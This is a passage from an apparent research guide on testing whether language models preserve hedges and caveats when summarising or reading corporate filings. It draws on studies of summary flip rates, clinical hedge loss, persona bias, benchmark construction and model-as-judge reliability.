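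The Facebook and Globus cases also show why the question has to name a single event, since a breach can have happened without having damaged the company's reputation. The tester can ask separately whether a breach has harmed the company's reputation. The right answer is "not stated" in all three versions. A model that answers "yes" for the "have and could" version has wrongly treated the admission of a breach as an admission of damage.

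For the version with the note to the accounts, the model needs the whole filing, because the right answer based on the risk factor section alone is "not stated". If the model fails, the tester can move the note next to the warning and ask again. A model that then answers correctly understands both passages but did not connect them across the filing. Allmendinger and colleagues labelled short passages, so a risk they correctly labelled "hypothetical" based on the passage can still be one that the rest of the filing reports as having happened.

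Terrell concludes that a company may sometimes need to disclose a past event "at least somewhere in the disclosure document", but the disclosure need not be next to the warning. A model that reads only the risk factors could therefore miss an event that the company properly disclosed elsewhere.

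## What summaries of filings leave out

Someone who reads only a model's summary of a filing depends on what the model keeps. A short summary has to omit most of the filing, so an omission is an error only when the missing words would have changed how the reader understood the rest. For example, a summary might report a growth forecast but omit the pending permit that the forecast depends on.

A summary can be rich in information and still leave out every caveat. In *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev had GPT-3.5 summarise corporate disclosures, partly to measure how much of the text was redundant. They found the summaries richer in information, according to *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024). An analyst at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, later had models summarise the 10-K of every S&P 500 company. The summaries looked excellent,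 but they focused on business descriptions and missed critical information that the analyst would have caught.

### How a summary changes a decision

Lee and colleagues tested whether a summary leads to the same investment decision as its source. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 earnings call transcripts. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. The test had three steps:

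1. A model condenses the document into exactly 20 bullet points, choosing the facts it considers most material.
2. Another model, the decision model, reads the original document and gives three probabilities for the company's share return over the next quarter: below −5% ("bear"), between −5% and +5% ("neutral"), and above +5% ("bull"). It may use only the document.
3. The same decision model reads the summary and answers the same question.

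Lee and colleagues averaged three answers for each text and treated the most probable label as the decision. The flip rate is the share of documents for which the summary leads to a different decision from the original. They also measured how far the probabilities moved:

distance = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|)

The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to labels that had none before. It can reveal shifts that the flip rate misses, as these invented results show:

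| Company | Bear / neutral / bull from original | Bear / neutral / bull from summary | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% / 45% / 35% | 20% / 35% / 45% | Flips from neutral to bull | 0.10 |
| B | 10% / 80% / 10% | 30% / 60% / 10% | Stays neutral | 0.20 |

The summary of company B's report moved the probabilities twice as far, but only company A's counts as a flip.

Models do not always give the same answer twice, so some decisions would change even if no summary were involved. To measure this noise floor, Lee and colleagues had the decision models read the originals again. The decision changed for 7.0% of management discussions and 5.7% of earnings calls. When the models instead read plain summaries by GPT-5.4 mini, the decision changed for 31.5% of management discussions and 24.9% of calls. These figures are averages over two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and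 Claude Haiku 4.5.

Lee and colleagues varied the length of the summaries from 5 to 40 bullet points on 150 of the documents. The distance fell as the summaries grew longer, but the flip rate stayed well above the noise floor.

### The facts that disappear

To find out what the summaries left out, Lee and colleagues used a model to split each source into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main investment signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts affect how to interpret a headline fact, for instance by adding a caveat, a comparison or a cause. The rest are boilerplate.

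Context made up 25% of the facts in the management discussions but only 9% of those in the plain summaries, or about two facts in a list of 20 instead of five. Earnings calls are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullet points, and their summaries kept most of the context.

The instructions probably caused some of this loss, because they required each bullet point to contain exactly one fact. "Revenue rose 12%, half of it from a one-off order" would therefore take up two of the 20 bullet points, and the model could easily drop the one-off order. A summary in ordinary prose might keep more caveats.

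Lee and colleagues then added some of the missing facts to the summaries that had flipped a decision and had the decision model read them again. For management discussions, restoring context facts brought back the original decision in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts did so in 16 to 19%. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% for context facts and 19 to 27% for the others.

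The comparison shows that extra length alone does not explain the recovery. But the result is partly built into the labels, because the labelling model had to assess whether removing a fact would change how the decision model interpreted a headline. Restoring context also did not recover most of the flipped decisions, so missing caveats are only part of the explanation.

### Two remedies

The simpler remedy is to ask for context. Lee and colleagues told the summarising model to keep the comparison that gives a number its meaning and any caveats that materially change the interpretation, though the summary still had 20 bullet points.

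In the other remedy, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each write a summary under the instructions to keep context. An auditing model then searches the source for passages on which the summaries differ, checks whether either summary claims more than the source supports, and chooses one. It may not edit the chosen summary, because edits in early trials tended to break the context that the summary had preserved.

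A Lockheed Martin earnings call shows how the audit works. Management said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, was fluid and not yet quantifiable. It also warned that it could not rule out further problems on older programmes on which it had already taken charges. GPT-5.4 mini's summary listed "Munitions and Golden Dome" as the main new upside and omitted the warning, while DeepSeek's kept both qualifications. The audit chose DeepSeek's summary, which led to the same neutral decision as the transcript, whereas GPT-5.4 mini's would have changed the decision to "bull".

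| Text given to the decision model | Flip rate, management discussions | Flip rate, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary with instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Audited choice between two summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

For management discussions, the audited summaries removed about half of the excess over the noise floor. The instructions alone achieved most of that reduction, and the extra benefit of the audit was not statistically significant. For earnings calls, the instructions made no significant difference, and the audited summaries were significantly better than the plain ones for only one of the two decision models.

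The summarising model's instructions also stated that a decision model would make a bear, neutral or bull judgement from the summary, and that the goal was to preserve that decision. This is an unusual advantage, and a summary for a human reader with a different question might improve less.

### Changed decisions and lost hedges

The flip rate is a poor measure of how faithfully a model handles hedges, because a summary can change a decision even if it keeps every hedge. For example, a summary that reports a 12% rise in revenue but omits the one-off order behind half the growth makes the company look healthier, although the omitted fact was not hedged. Removing a hedge may also leave the decision unchanged. If a report is already gloomy, changing "we may lose our largest customer" to "the company will lose its largest customer" leaves the decision at "bear". The flip rate does show that omissions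 matter to whoever uses the summary.

Hedging also had little effect on how facts were sorted. The labelling model was instructed not to count a fact as context merely because it was hedged, and to skip standard disclaimers about forecasts. The drop from 25% to 9% therefore mostly reflects the loss of comparisons, causes and substantive caveats rather than of words like "may".

The decision makers were also models, and small ones. Their decisions were fairly stable, agreeing about 90% of the time across repeated readings of the same source, but human analysts might react differently. An analyst who sees "revenue rose 12%" without a comparison may look up last year's growth, which the decision model could not do. Lee and colleagues say future work should compare the results with human judgements.

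Some summarising models shifted decisions towards "bear" and others towards "bull", and the study did not find that summaries generally make companies look safer or riskier. An average over several models could therefore hide a consistent shift in each. When two models summarised the same document, their summaries led to different decisions about a quarter of the time.

Summaries in other fields also shift the framing of their sources in both directions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the older models it covers changed the framing of 14.5 to 16% of the texts they summarised. In news interviews, shifts from neutral to negative were about as common as shifts from negative to neutral. In product reviews, the most common shift was from positive to neutral.

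Grieser, Cookson and colleagues ask a similar question about risk factor sections. According to LeCompte, in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, they had four models summarise these sections and earnings calls from S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2024. They count omission, where a summary leaves out something in the source, separately from injection, where it adds something. A flip rate combines the two, although they need different remedies. Asking a model to keep caveats may reduce omissions but will not necessarily stop it from adding a cause or a prediction.

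Lee and colleagues also tried their summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns, measuring how well its predictions ranked companies by their next-quarter returns. Compared with the original documents, the audited summaries raised this measure by 8.3%, while plain summaries lowered it by about 12.5%. Losing context can evidently hurt forecasts, but a summary that yields better forecasts than its source has probably helped by removing distractions, which is different from conveying the source faithfully.

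### Lost hedges in medical summaries

Medicine offers a more direct test of whether models keep hedges. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu collected 1,200 clinical documents, including hospital discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. They marked 9,184 phrases that show how certain a doctor was about a condition, using five levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | "no evidence of" |
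| Probable | "likely" |
| Possible | "cannot exclude" |
| Undetermined | "unclear" |
| Mentioned only as something to check | "rule out" |

Three models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. They did each task twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with an added warning not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. With ordinary instructions, between a third and just over half of the marked conditions appeared in the output. The table covers only the conditions that appeared and gives the range across the three models.

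| Task | Instructions | Same level of certainty | Stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician | Ordinary | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for a clinician | Keep hedges | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Rewrite for a patient | Ordinary | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Rewrite for a patient | Keep hedges | 43–48% | 34–40% |

Most errors overstated the doctor's certainty, and models understated it in only 1 to 2% of cases. The warning helped in every comparison, especially in summaries, but even the best summaries stated about a quarter of the conditions more definitely than the doctor had.

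These rates are rough estimates of how often models lose hedges. Of the 9,184 marked phrases, 3,233 are denials such as "no evidence of", which contain no hedge, and the results for summaries and rewrites do not separate them from the hedged phrases. Software marked the phrases, and reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample correct. If the scoring missed paraphrases that keep the uncertainty, such as telling a patient "your doctors aren't sure yet", it would exaggerate the loss, particularly in the rewrites.

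Models often recognise hedges that they fail to keep in summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right level for 78% of phrases when Du, Lu and Qu presented them singly with definitions of the five levels, but it kept the right level only 46% of the time in its ordinary summaries. The two tasks used different mixes of phrases, so the gap is approximate, but it suggests that a model's score on a hedge classification test is a poor guide to how well its summaries preserve hedges.

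BERTScore, a common automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, also missed most of the problem. It rose only from 84.7% for Gemini's ordinary summaries to 86.5% for those with the warning, while the share of conditions with the right level of certainty rose from 46% to 63%.

### Overgeneral summaries of science

A summary can keep a hedge and still claim too much, by widening the group or period that a finding covers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three such changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models:

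- A result about the people in a study becomes a general statement about a whole group.
- A past-tense result moves into the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

In one trial, for example, a drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients but left out the 26-week period and the placebo comparison.

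Llama 3.3 70B introduced a broader claim in 71% of its summaries of medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o in 48% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. None of the Claude models generalised significantly more or less often than the original abstracts did. For full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries with expert-written ones from a medical journal's digest and found that the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these percentages may not apply to current ones.

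When Peters and Chin-Yee told some models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. DeepSeek's rate of new overgeneralisations rose from 29% to 67%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%. In the clinical benchmark, by contrast, models improved when the instructions mentioned hedged statements. The models and tasks differed, but telling a model what to keep appears to be safer than asking for accuracy in general.

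Many of the overgeneral summaries still contained words like "suggests" or "may", so counting hedges would not have caught them. Summaries of filings can have the same flaw. If a company writes "Orders from European hospitals fell in the third quarter and may remain low", the summary "Demand may remain low" keeps the hedge but extends the problem to every customer.

### What carries over to filings

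The medical and scientific results suggest that models generally drop or widen qualifications when they shorten a text. Lee and colleagues found a similar loss of context in filings, and they reduced its effects in management discussions with specific instructions. The gap between recognising a hedge and keeping it probably exists in filings too, since nothing about it depends on medicine.

The rates do not carry over, partly because doctors and companies hedge for different reasons. A doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" is usually describing the evidence about one patient, and a colleague may order another scan because of the word "possible". A summary that drops it loses information about the patient, whereas a lawyer's routine "may" in a filing often carries little information about likelihood.

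Because of this difference, keeping every hedge is a sensible goal for a discharge summary but not for a summary of a filing. A summary of a 13-page risk factor section that kept every "may" and "could" would have little room for the facts that distinguish the company from its competitors. Omitting a generic warning is often reasonable, but restating it without its hedge is always wrong. A score for summaries should therefore count omitted claims separately from claims that lose their hedge, as the clinical benchmark does.

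Some hedges in filings resemble a doctor's. A company that calls a loss on a lawsuit "reasonably possible" has assessed that particular case, and the term has accounting consequences. The statement "We expect to receive approval in June, but the regulator has asked for more data" also describes specific evidence. The medical findings are more relevant to passages like these than to boilerplate.

The direction of the error is harder to generalise from clinical documents to filings. Most of the conditions in the clinical documents are illnesses or injuries, so removing a hedge usually makes the patient look sicker. In a filing, the effect depends on whether the claim is adverse or favourable. Scientific summaries are a closer parallel in this respect, because a broader claim can exaggerate a treatment's benefits as easily as its risks.

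Bloomberg Government reported that some companies write their filings with models' weaknesses in mind. If the practice spreads, tests on older filings will understate how much summaries leave out of new ones.

### How an assigned role tilts the reading

Users often tell a model to act as a particular kind of analyst before they give it a filing. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the model's judgement, using twelve openly available models and 3,575 annual and quarterly reports that S&P 500 companies filed between 2013 and 2024.

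Each model assessed every filing once as a neutral analyst and once in each of nine roles, such as a short seller, who profits when a share price falls, or a long-only investor, who buys shares hoping they will rise. Each time, it gave two scores from −1 (very negative for investors) to +1 (very positive). The evidence score was supposed to reflect only the filing, and the instructions said it must not depend on the role. The personalised score could take the investor's aims into account.

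The role could affect the evidence score by changing which passages the model read or how it interpreted them. In the first arrangement, a search tool picked eight passages to suit the role. DeepSeek-V3.1 received text from the risk factor section 21% of the time as a short seller and 14% of the time as a long-only investor. In the second arrangement, every role received the same eight passages. The table shows how far the short seller's evidence score was from the neutral analyst's.

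| Model | Passages chosen for the role | Same passages for every role |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −0.74 | −0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | −0.47 | −0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Across the twelve models and four roles with strong effects, 69% of the shift in scores remained when the passages were the same, so most of it came from interpretation. The short seller role did not affect Gemma 4's scores, but as a credit analyst the model scored filings 0.30 higher than as a neutral analyst, or 0.17 higher with the same passages.

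One extreme case involved a Coca-Cola quarterly report from October 2023 that disclosed $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments and a costly tax dispute. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the report a positive evidence score in the role of a long-only investor and a negative score in the role of a short seller, even when it had the same passages in both roles.

Asaad and colleagues claim only that the evidence score should not change with the role, not that the neutral score is correct. Some of the instructions in the roles conflicted with keeping that score constant. The short seller role, for example, included an instruction to "probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk", so a low score partly reflects a failure to set one instruction aside when following another. The scores cover the overall outlook, so a role might shift them by changing how a model reads "may", how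 much weight it gives to a lawsuit, or both.

A check against share returns could miss this tilt, because a short seller's scores can all be too low and still rank companies usefully. In most roles, shares returned more over the next year after filings in the top fifth of evidence scores than after those in the bottom fifth, by about 3 percentage points on average.

The problem was smaller when the prompt described the investor instead of assigning the model the investor's role. In this third arrangement, the prompt kept the model as a neutral analyst and added a separate line describing the user as worried about large losses and attentive to debt and bad news. The evidence score shifted 51 to 87% less than with the short seller role. The user's outlook still had some effect, and with DeepSeek-V3.1 the remaining shift was two to four times as large for companies worth less than $10 billion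 as for those worth more than $50 billion. It would be more cautious to have the model summarise the filing before giving it any information about the reader, then ask for tailored advice separately.

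## Building a test and reading its errors

Researchers have built many finance benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. Most measure whether a model can find facts in a filing, calculate with them and compare companies. A model can do all this well and still turn a "may" into a "will", so a test of hedged wording needs its own passages, labels and scores.

### What existing finance benchmarks measure

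*Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) describes three financial benchmarks. TAT-QA has more than 16,000 questions that combine tables and text, and FinanceBench has more than 10,000 about SEC filings. SECQUE has only 565 questions, written by experts, but one of its four categories covers risk factors.

*Fin-RATE*, from February 2026, comes closer to an analyst's work. Its 7,500 questions are divided equally among single passages, comparisons between companies, and changes at one company over several years. Across 17 models, accuracy was 18.60% lower on questions about several years than on single passages, and 14.35% lower on comparisons between companies. Models invented comparisons, mixed up companies and attached facts to the wrong year.

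The way the researchers made the questions limits what the test can show about hedges. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions and answers, and then both it and Qwen3-235B checked them. The researchers discarded any question that either model faulted, and people reviewed the rest. This removes bad questions, but it probably also removes many passages that careful readers disagree about. For questions about several companies or years, DeepSeek-V3.2 worked from summaries of the filings, so a hedge missing from a summary may also be missing from the reference answer.

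Answer accuracy also doesn't show in which direction a model misread a hedge. Suppose a company writes that its main supplier "may stop deliveries". One model answers that the supplier will stop deliveries, and another answers that the chance is negligible. A strict marker rejects both answers, so the accuracy score doesn't show that the first overstates the risk and the second understates it. *Fin-RATE* sorts errors into 13 types, such as retrieval failures and faulty financial reasoning, which helps to find the source of an error but not its direction.

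### Choosing the passages

A tester should divide filings by section, year and industry, then draw passages from every combination. Three sections, three years and five industries give 45 combinations, so ten passages from each make a test of 450. Gun (2026) used a similar design in *From Prompt to Variable*, drawing 600 annual reports from each year between 2000 and 2025, 200 from each of three size groups. Equal groups allow fair comparisons between kinds of filing, but the tester must reweight the results to estimate a model's average error across all filings.

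Software often splits filings into sections incorrectly. Of Gun's 15,600 reports, 3,202 had no risk factor section in the archive, and another 1,271 had only a placeholder, such as a notice that the company was exempt. Among 40 risk factor sections that Gun examined closely, three contained text from the management discussion instead. The tester should therefore check each passage against the original filing.

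The sample should include companies that later failed. Failing companies are more likely to write about missed debt payments and doubts over their survival, where misreading a hedge matters most. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2% discussed the effect of leaving out failed companies. *Fin-RATE* selected companies with many years of annual reports, which excludes those that collapsed soon after listing.

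The number of passages determines how small an error the test can detect. If the signed risk errors for one kind of wording have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% margin around their mean is about 1.96 × 0.2 / √n, or 0.08 with 25 passages and 0.04 with 100. Passages from the same company often share wording and add less information, so taking one or two from each of many companies is better.

### Writing minimal pairs

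The safest way to make a minimal pair is to change a few words by hand. Longer passages may need a model to rewrite them, and a model can easily change too much.

Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, had Llama 3 70B rewrite managers' remarks from earnings calls. Each rewrite strengthened one feature, such as confidence, optimism or uncertainty, and was supposed to leave the figures unchanged. Another instance of the same model checked the rewrites, and Matera kept only those it clearly approved. A separate model, trained on real calls, then predicted how analysts' forecasts would change in response.

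This procedure has two weaknesses as a template for hedge tests. The same model writes and checks the rewrites, so it may overlook its own mistakes. The instructions also allowed changes in substance. To increase uncertainty, the model had to highlight market challenges and operational risks, which could introduce a risk the managers never mentioned. To increase confidence, it had to avoid hedging, which can turn "we may expand" into a promise. Matera masked every number in the calls before the predicting model read them, so an altered figure in a rewrite could not affect the predictions. A test of filings can't mask the numbers, because they are often part of the claim.

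Testers should expect to lose many pairs at the checking stage. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with 500 pairs of answers and had a model rewrite each pair so that the worse answer sounded more assertive and the better one less so. A stronger model then checked whether the better answer was still better, and 351 pairs remained.

For a pair of passages from a filing, three checks catch most unwanted changes:

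1. Software lists every word that differs, and the tester rejects the pair if anything outside the target wording has changed.
2. A person who does not know the purpose of the pair reads both passages and notes any difference in facts.
3. The model under test answers a control question about each passage, such as how many suppliers the company has. Its answer should stay the same.

### Labels from several professions

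Turtel and colleagues note that risk disclosures rarely quantify likelihood, so most reference probabilities have to come from people. Accountants are best suited to label notes to the accounts, lawyers to judge what a caution covers, and analysts to rate how serious a risk is. All three groups should also label some of the same passages, to show whether they disagree because of the wording or because of professional habit.

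Analysts may give uncertain wording too little weight, which could affect their labels. In Matera's simulation, more uncertain wording lowered the model's prediction of analysts' earnings forecasts by about 9 basis points of the share price, but lowered its prediction of actual earnings by 41. These are a model's estimates, however, and the rewrites may have added risks as well as changing the wording.

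Each labeller should work alone, choose a category (with "not stated" as an option), and give a lowest and highest probability where the text supports them. The tester can then combine the ranges by taking the median of each end. For example, if five people give 10–30%, 20–40%, 25–50%, 30–50% and 40–60%, the median low is 25% and the median high is 50%, so the reference range is 25–50%. If the labellers split into two distant groups, the tester should keep both ranges, because a single range between them might match nobody's reading.

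Wide ranges make a test easy, since almost any answer falls inside them. The tester should report the average width of the ranges and score each labeller against a range made from the others' answers. In the example, one labeller answered 40–60%, and the other four people's answers give a range of 22.5–45%. The labeller's midpoint is 50%, which is above the top of that range by 5 percentage points, an error of 0.05. The average of these errors shows how closely a model could reasonably match the panel.

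The model should also answer with a category or number rather than in hedged prose. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models and found that the confidence behind a model's "likely" or "perhaps" shifted between tasks. They studied confidence in quiz-style answers, not readings of filings, but a tester who scores such prose faces the same difficulty.

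### Company names and recall

A model may answer from what it remembers about a company instead of from the passage. Researchers often mask the company's name to reduce this risk. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) replaces every company name and ticker symbol with a numbered placeholder. Some finance studies listed in *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) also mask products or dates.

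Masking often fails to hide the company. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, collected 109 earnings calls from companies that later had to correct their accounts, and 218 calls from similar companies that did not. They masked company names, tickers and people's names, but a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model still named the exact ticker for 66% of the calls.

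The model also predicted the corrections almost as well without the call transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.665 with the full transcript and 0.651 with only the company's name and the date. The model was released after the corrections, so its training data may have included some of them. Efe and colleagues recommend reporting both the recognition rate and the name-only score.

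A paragraph from a filing contains fewer clues to the company's identity than a whole earnings call, so models will probably recognise fewer companies from it. The tester can measure this by asking the model, after the main question, which company wrote the passage. The tester can also ask the main question in a separate session, giving the model only the company's name and the date. Comparing errors on recognised and unrecognised companies is less reliable, because famous companies differ from obscure ones in other ways. Testing the same passage once with the real company name and once with an invented one avoids this problem.

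Recent filings provide further protection, because a filing published after a model's release cannot have been in its original training data. The release date is a safer threshold than the developer's stated training cutoff. Kong and colleagues cite cases in which models had information about events after their stated cutoffs. The tester should turn off web search, and should record the version and date of each run because developers update models that run on their servers.

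Even a new filing can trigger associations a model learned in training, since companies reuse wording and training data reflects their reputations. Kong and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to favour large companies' shares when given conflicting information. Name checks will matter even more if the SEC's proposed exemption leaves mainly large, well-known companies publishing risk factors.

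### Separating errors from noise

Repeated runs show how much of a model's response to an edit is chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent models each of 972 unaltered prompts twice, then subtracted the noise floor from the effect of their edits:

excess = share of answers that change after an edit − share that change on plain repetition

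Suppose a tester replaces "could" with "might", which should make no difference, and a model changes its answer for 18% of passages. If the model changes 7% of its answers when given the original passages again, the excess over repetition alone is 11 percentage points.

This correction can reverse a comparison. Lukassen and colleagues compared general language models from 2026 with decision models, which rarely change an answer by chance. The typical decision model looked more robust than the typical language model in eight of eleven tests before the correction, but in only three after it. To exclude very small effects, Lukassen and colleagues called a model biased only if the 95% interval for the excess lay entirely above 5 points.

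Noise can raise a model's mean absolute error without changing its mean signed error. If the reference is 30% and a model answers 20% once and 40% the next time, its mean signed error is zero but its mean absolute error is 10 percentage points. Averaging several answers to each item before scoring removes most of this effect. The tester should report the spread of the answers separately, because it affects anyone who asks the model only once.

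### How scoring rules changed one study's results

The rules for counting a model's answers can change a result even when the answers stay the same. Gun's November 2026 study measured this with four configurations of open models: two versions of Gemma 4, a Qwen model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Each read sections of the 15,600 annual reports and listed risk factors, economic shocks that had affected or were affecting the company, and shocks the company expected. A shock was an event that affected the whole economy or an industry. The models could choose from 42 named events, such as Brexit and COVID-19, or use an "other" label, and had to support each entry with a quotation.

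Gun stored the models' answers and rescored them under different rules, without querying the models again. One rule concerned quotations that did not match the filing. The original system rejected all three lists if any one failed a check. For the chip company Skyworks Solutions, four of the 32 quotations in the list of risk factors were faulty, so the system also discarded two valid lists of shocks.

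When Gun accepted each list separately, the share of risk factor sections for which all four configurations gave usable answers on past or current shocks rose from 77.6% to 98.6%. The original rule had mostly removed older and longer sections. Among reports filed in 2009, during the financial crisis, the share in which at least one configuration found a shock rose from 79.5% to 83.5%.

Two other rules, which sections counted and whether the "other" label counted, had larger effects. Gun varied both, using 8,987 reports for which every configuration had complete answers. The table gives the results for the smaller Gemma model. The last column shows how much more often reports with a shock showed signs of trouble with debt, after adjusting for section length, year and industry.

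| Sections | Labels | Reports with a past or current shock | Difference in debt trouble (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Named events | 33.7% | −2.96 |
| Risk factors, business description and management discussion | Named events | 45.6% | −2.06 |
| Risk factors | Named events and "other" | 69.0% | +0.02 |
| Risk factors, business description and management discussion | Named events and "other" | 89.4% | +5.28 |

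Companies that reported a shock seemed less likely to have debt trouble under the narrowest rules and more likely under the broadest, although the model's answers were the same. The sign reversed for all four configurations, but the change was statistically detectable for only two. For the smaller Gemma model, the change was no longer detectable after Gun removed placeholder sections and "other" entries that mentioned problems such as losses or bankruptcy, and adjusted for the length of all three sections.

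Many entries were also wrong under a strict definition. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol judged 700 entries for past or current shocks. An entry passed only if its quotation supported the event, the event affected an economy or industry, the label was correct, and the company was actually affected. Between 25 and 44% of entries passed, depending on the judge and the group of entries.

An effect that "could" or "may" occur failed the last requirement. Without it, about 60 to 65% of entries passed. Claude Opus 5.5 found an actual effect in only 53 to 68% of entries, even though the instructions had asked for shocks that had affected or were affecting the company. This suggests that models often record possible effects as actual ones. Nobody checked the judges' verdicts on these entries, but both judges correctly classified 60 short passages that Gun wrote to test the distinction.

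The strict definition was narrower than the models' original instructions, but this explains only a small part of the low pass rate. Gun estimated that 45% of the entries were correct under the original instructions, compared with 36% under the strict definition.

Someone running a hedge test must similarly decide whether a percentage counts as an error when the reference is "not stated", how to label "have and could", and what to do with unusable answers. Gun recommends publishing such rules with the data. It is also sensible to fix the rules before running the test, keep the raw answers and show how the results change under reasonable alternative rules.

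Gun treats unusable answers as missing and calculates the range of possible results. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right and 10 wrong, and gives 10 unusable answers, its accuracy lies between 80% and 90%. Dropping the unusable answers gives 89%, which overstates the model's accuracy if it gave unusable answers mainly on the hardest passages.

### Models as judges

Software can score categories and numbers, but the summaries have to be read, and testers often use another model for this. If that model is biased against hedged wording, it will mark down summaries that correctly keep a company's "may" and favour the overconfident ones that the test should catch.

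Some older models did penalize hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of a set of correct answers, but only 73.7% after the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure". GPT-4 Turbo, however, accepted slightly more of the answers when they were hedged. Human judges' accuracy barely changed, at 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them.

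Zhou and colleagues rewrote the worse of two answers to sound more assertive, then measured how often a model judge that had chosen correctly switched to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched on 5.9% of its correct choices and GPT-3.5 on 35.3%. They did not subtract the switches that would occur if the same comparison were simply repeated, so part of the smaller figure may be noise. The effect of assertive wording also depends on the judge's prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer sound more confident shifted verdicts by at most 2 percentage points with one kind of prompt and by 8 to 14 points with another.

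Newer judges have lost some biases but not all. Lukassen and colleagues found that, after accounting for noise, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for language models from 2026, compared with 21% and 37% for two models from 2024. The newer models reacted as strongly as the older ones to emotional tone and invented citations. The study did not test hedges, so it is unclear whether the newest judges still penalise them.

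The hedges in these experiments expressed the answerer's own doubt, whereas a good summary reports the company's doubt. A judge that reacts to hedging words could make the same mistake with both. To check for this, a tester can take summaries that people have marked as faithful, delete a hedge from half of them, and give them all to the judge. The judge should give lower scores only to the altered summaries.

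A judge needs to catch planted errors, but doing so doesn't show that it will be reliable on harder cases. Gun's two judges rejected all 90 entries with deliberately planted errors. Claude Opus 5.5 then accepted 57 of 60 entries that it had already accepted twice, while GPT-6.2 Sol accepted only 42 of them.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, as with the labels for evasive answers. In a related exercise, two outside readers judged whether 100 corrected quotations kept their original meaning, and Gun and a coauthor gave the same task to the two models. The models agreed with each other on 86 quotations, and the readers agreed with each other on 83. In six cases, both models chose one label and both readers chose another, so people should review some of the verdicts the models agree on.

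Narrow questions can make a judge more accurate. "Does the summary present the loss as certain, possible or not mentioned?" is less open to interpretation than "Is this summary faithful?" In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, a judge that scored separate criteria reached 81.6% accuracy on one set of answers, compared with 76.7% for a judge asked a single overall question. Some of that gain may have come from the human-labelled examples the researchers used to learn how to combine the criteria.

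### A scorecard for two models

A hypothetical test has 400 items, 100 for each of four kinds of wording. Each item asks for a probability, and an answer is correct if it falls inside the panel's range. For generic warnings, the tester asks how likely a serious loss is, adds a paragraph to the filing, and asks again. The error is the change in the model's answer minus the change in the panel's. For the other items, the error is the signed risk error, measured from the nearest edge of the range.

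| Wording | Model A: correct | Model A: mean signed error | Model A: mean absolute error | Model B: correct | Model B: mean signed error | Model B: mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic warnings | 50% | +0.12 | 0.12 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Forecasts with cautions | 90% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 60% | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Probability terms in notes | 90% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.02 |
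| Warnings about specific risks | 90% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| All | 80% | +0.03 | 0.04 | 80% | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The models have the same accuracy and mean absolute error. They differ overall only in mean signed error, and even that looks small. The breakdown shows that Model A strongly overstates generic warnings, while Model B understates the risk that forecasts will fail. With 100 items of each kind, the margin around either error would be about 0.03, so neither is likely to be due to chance.

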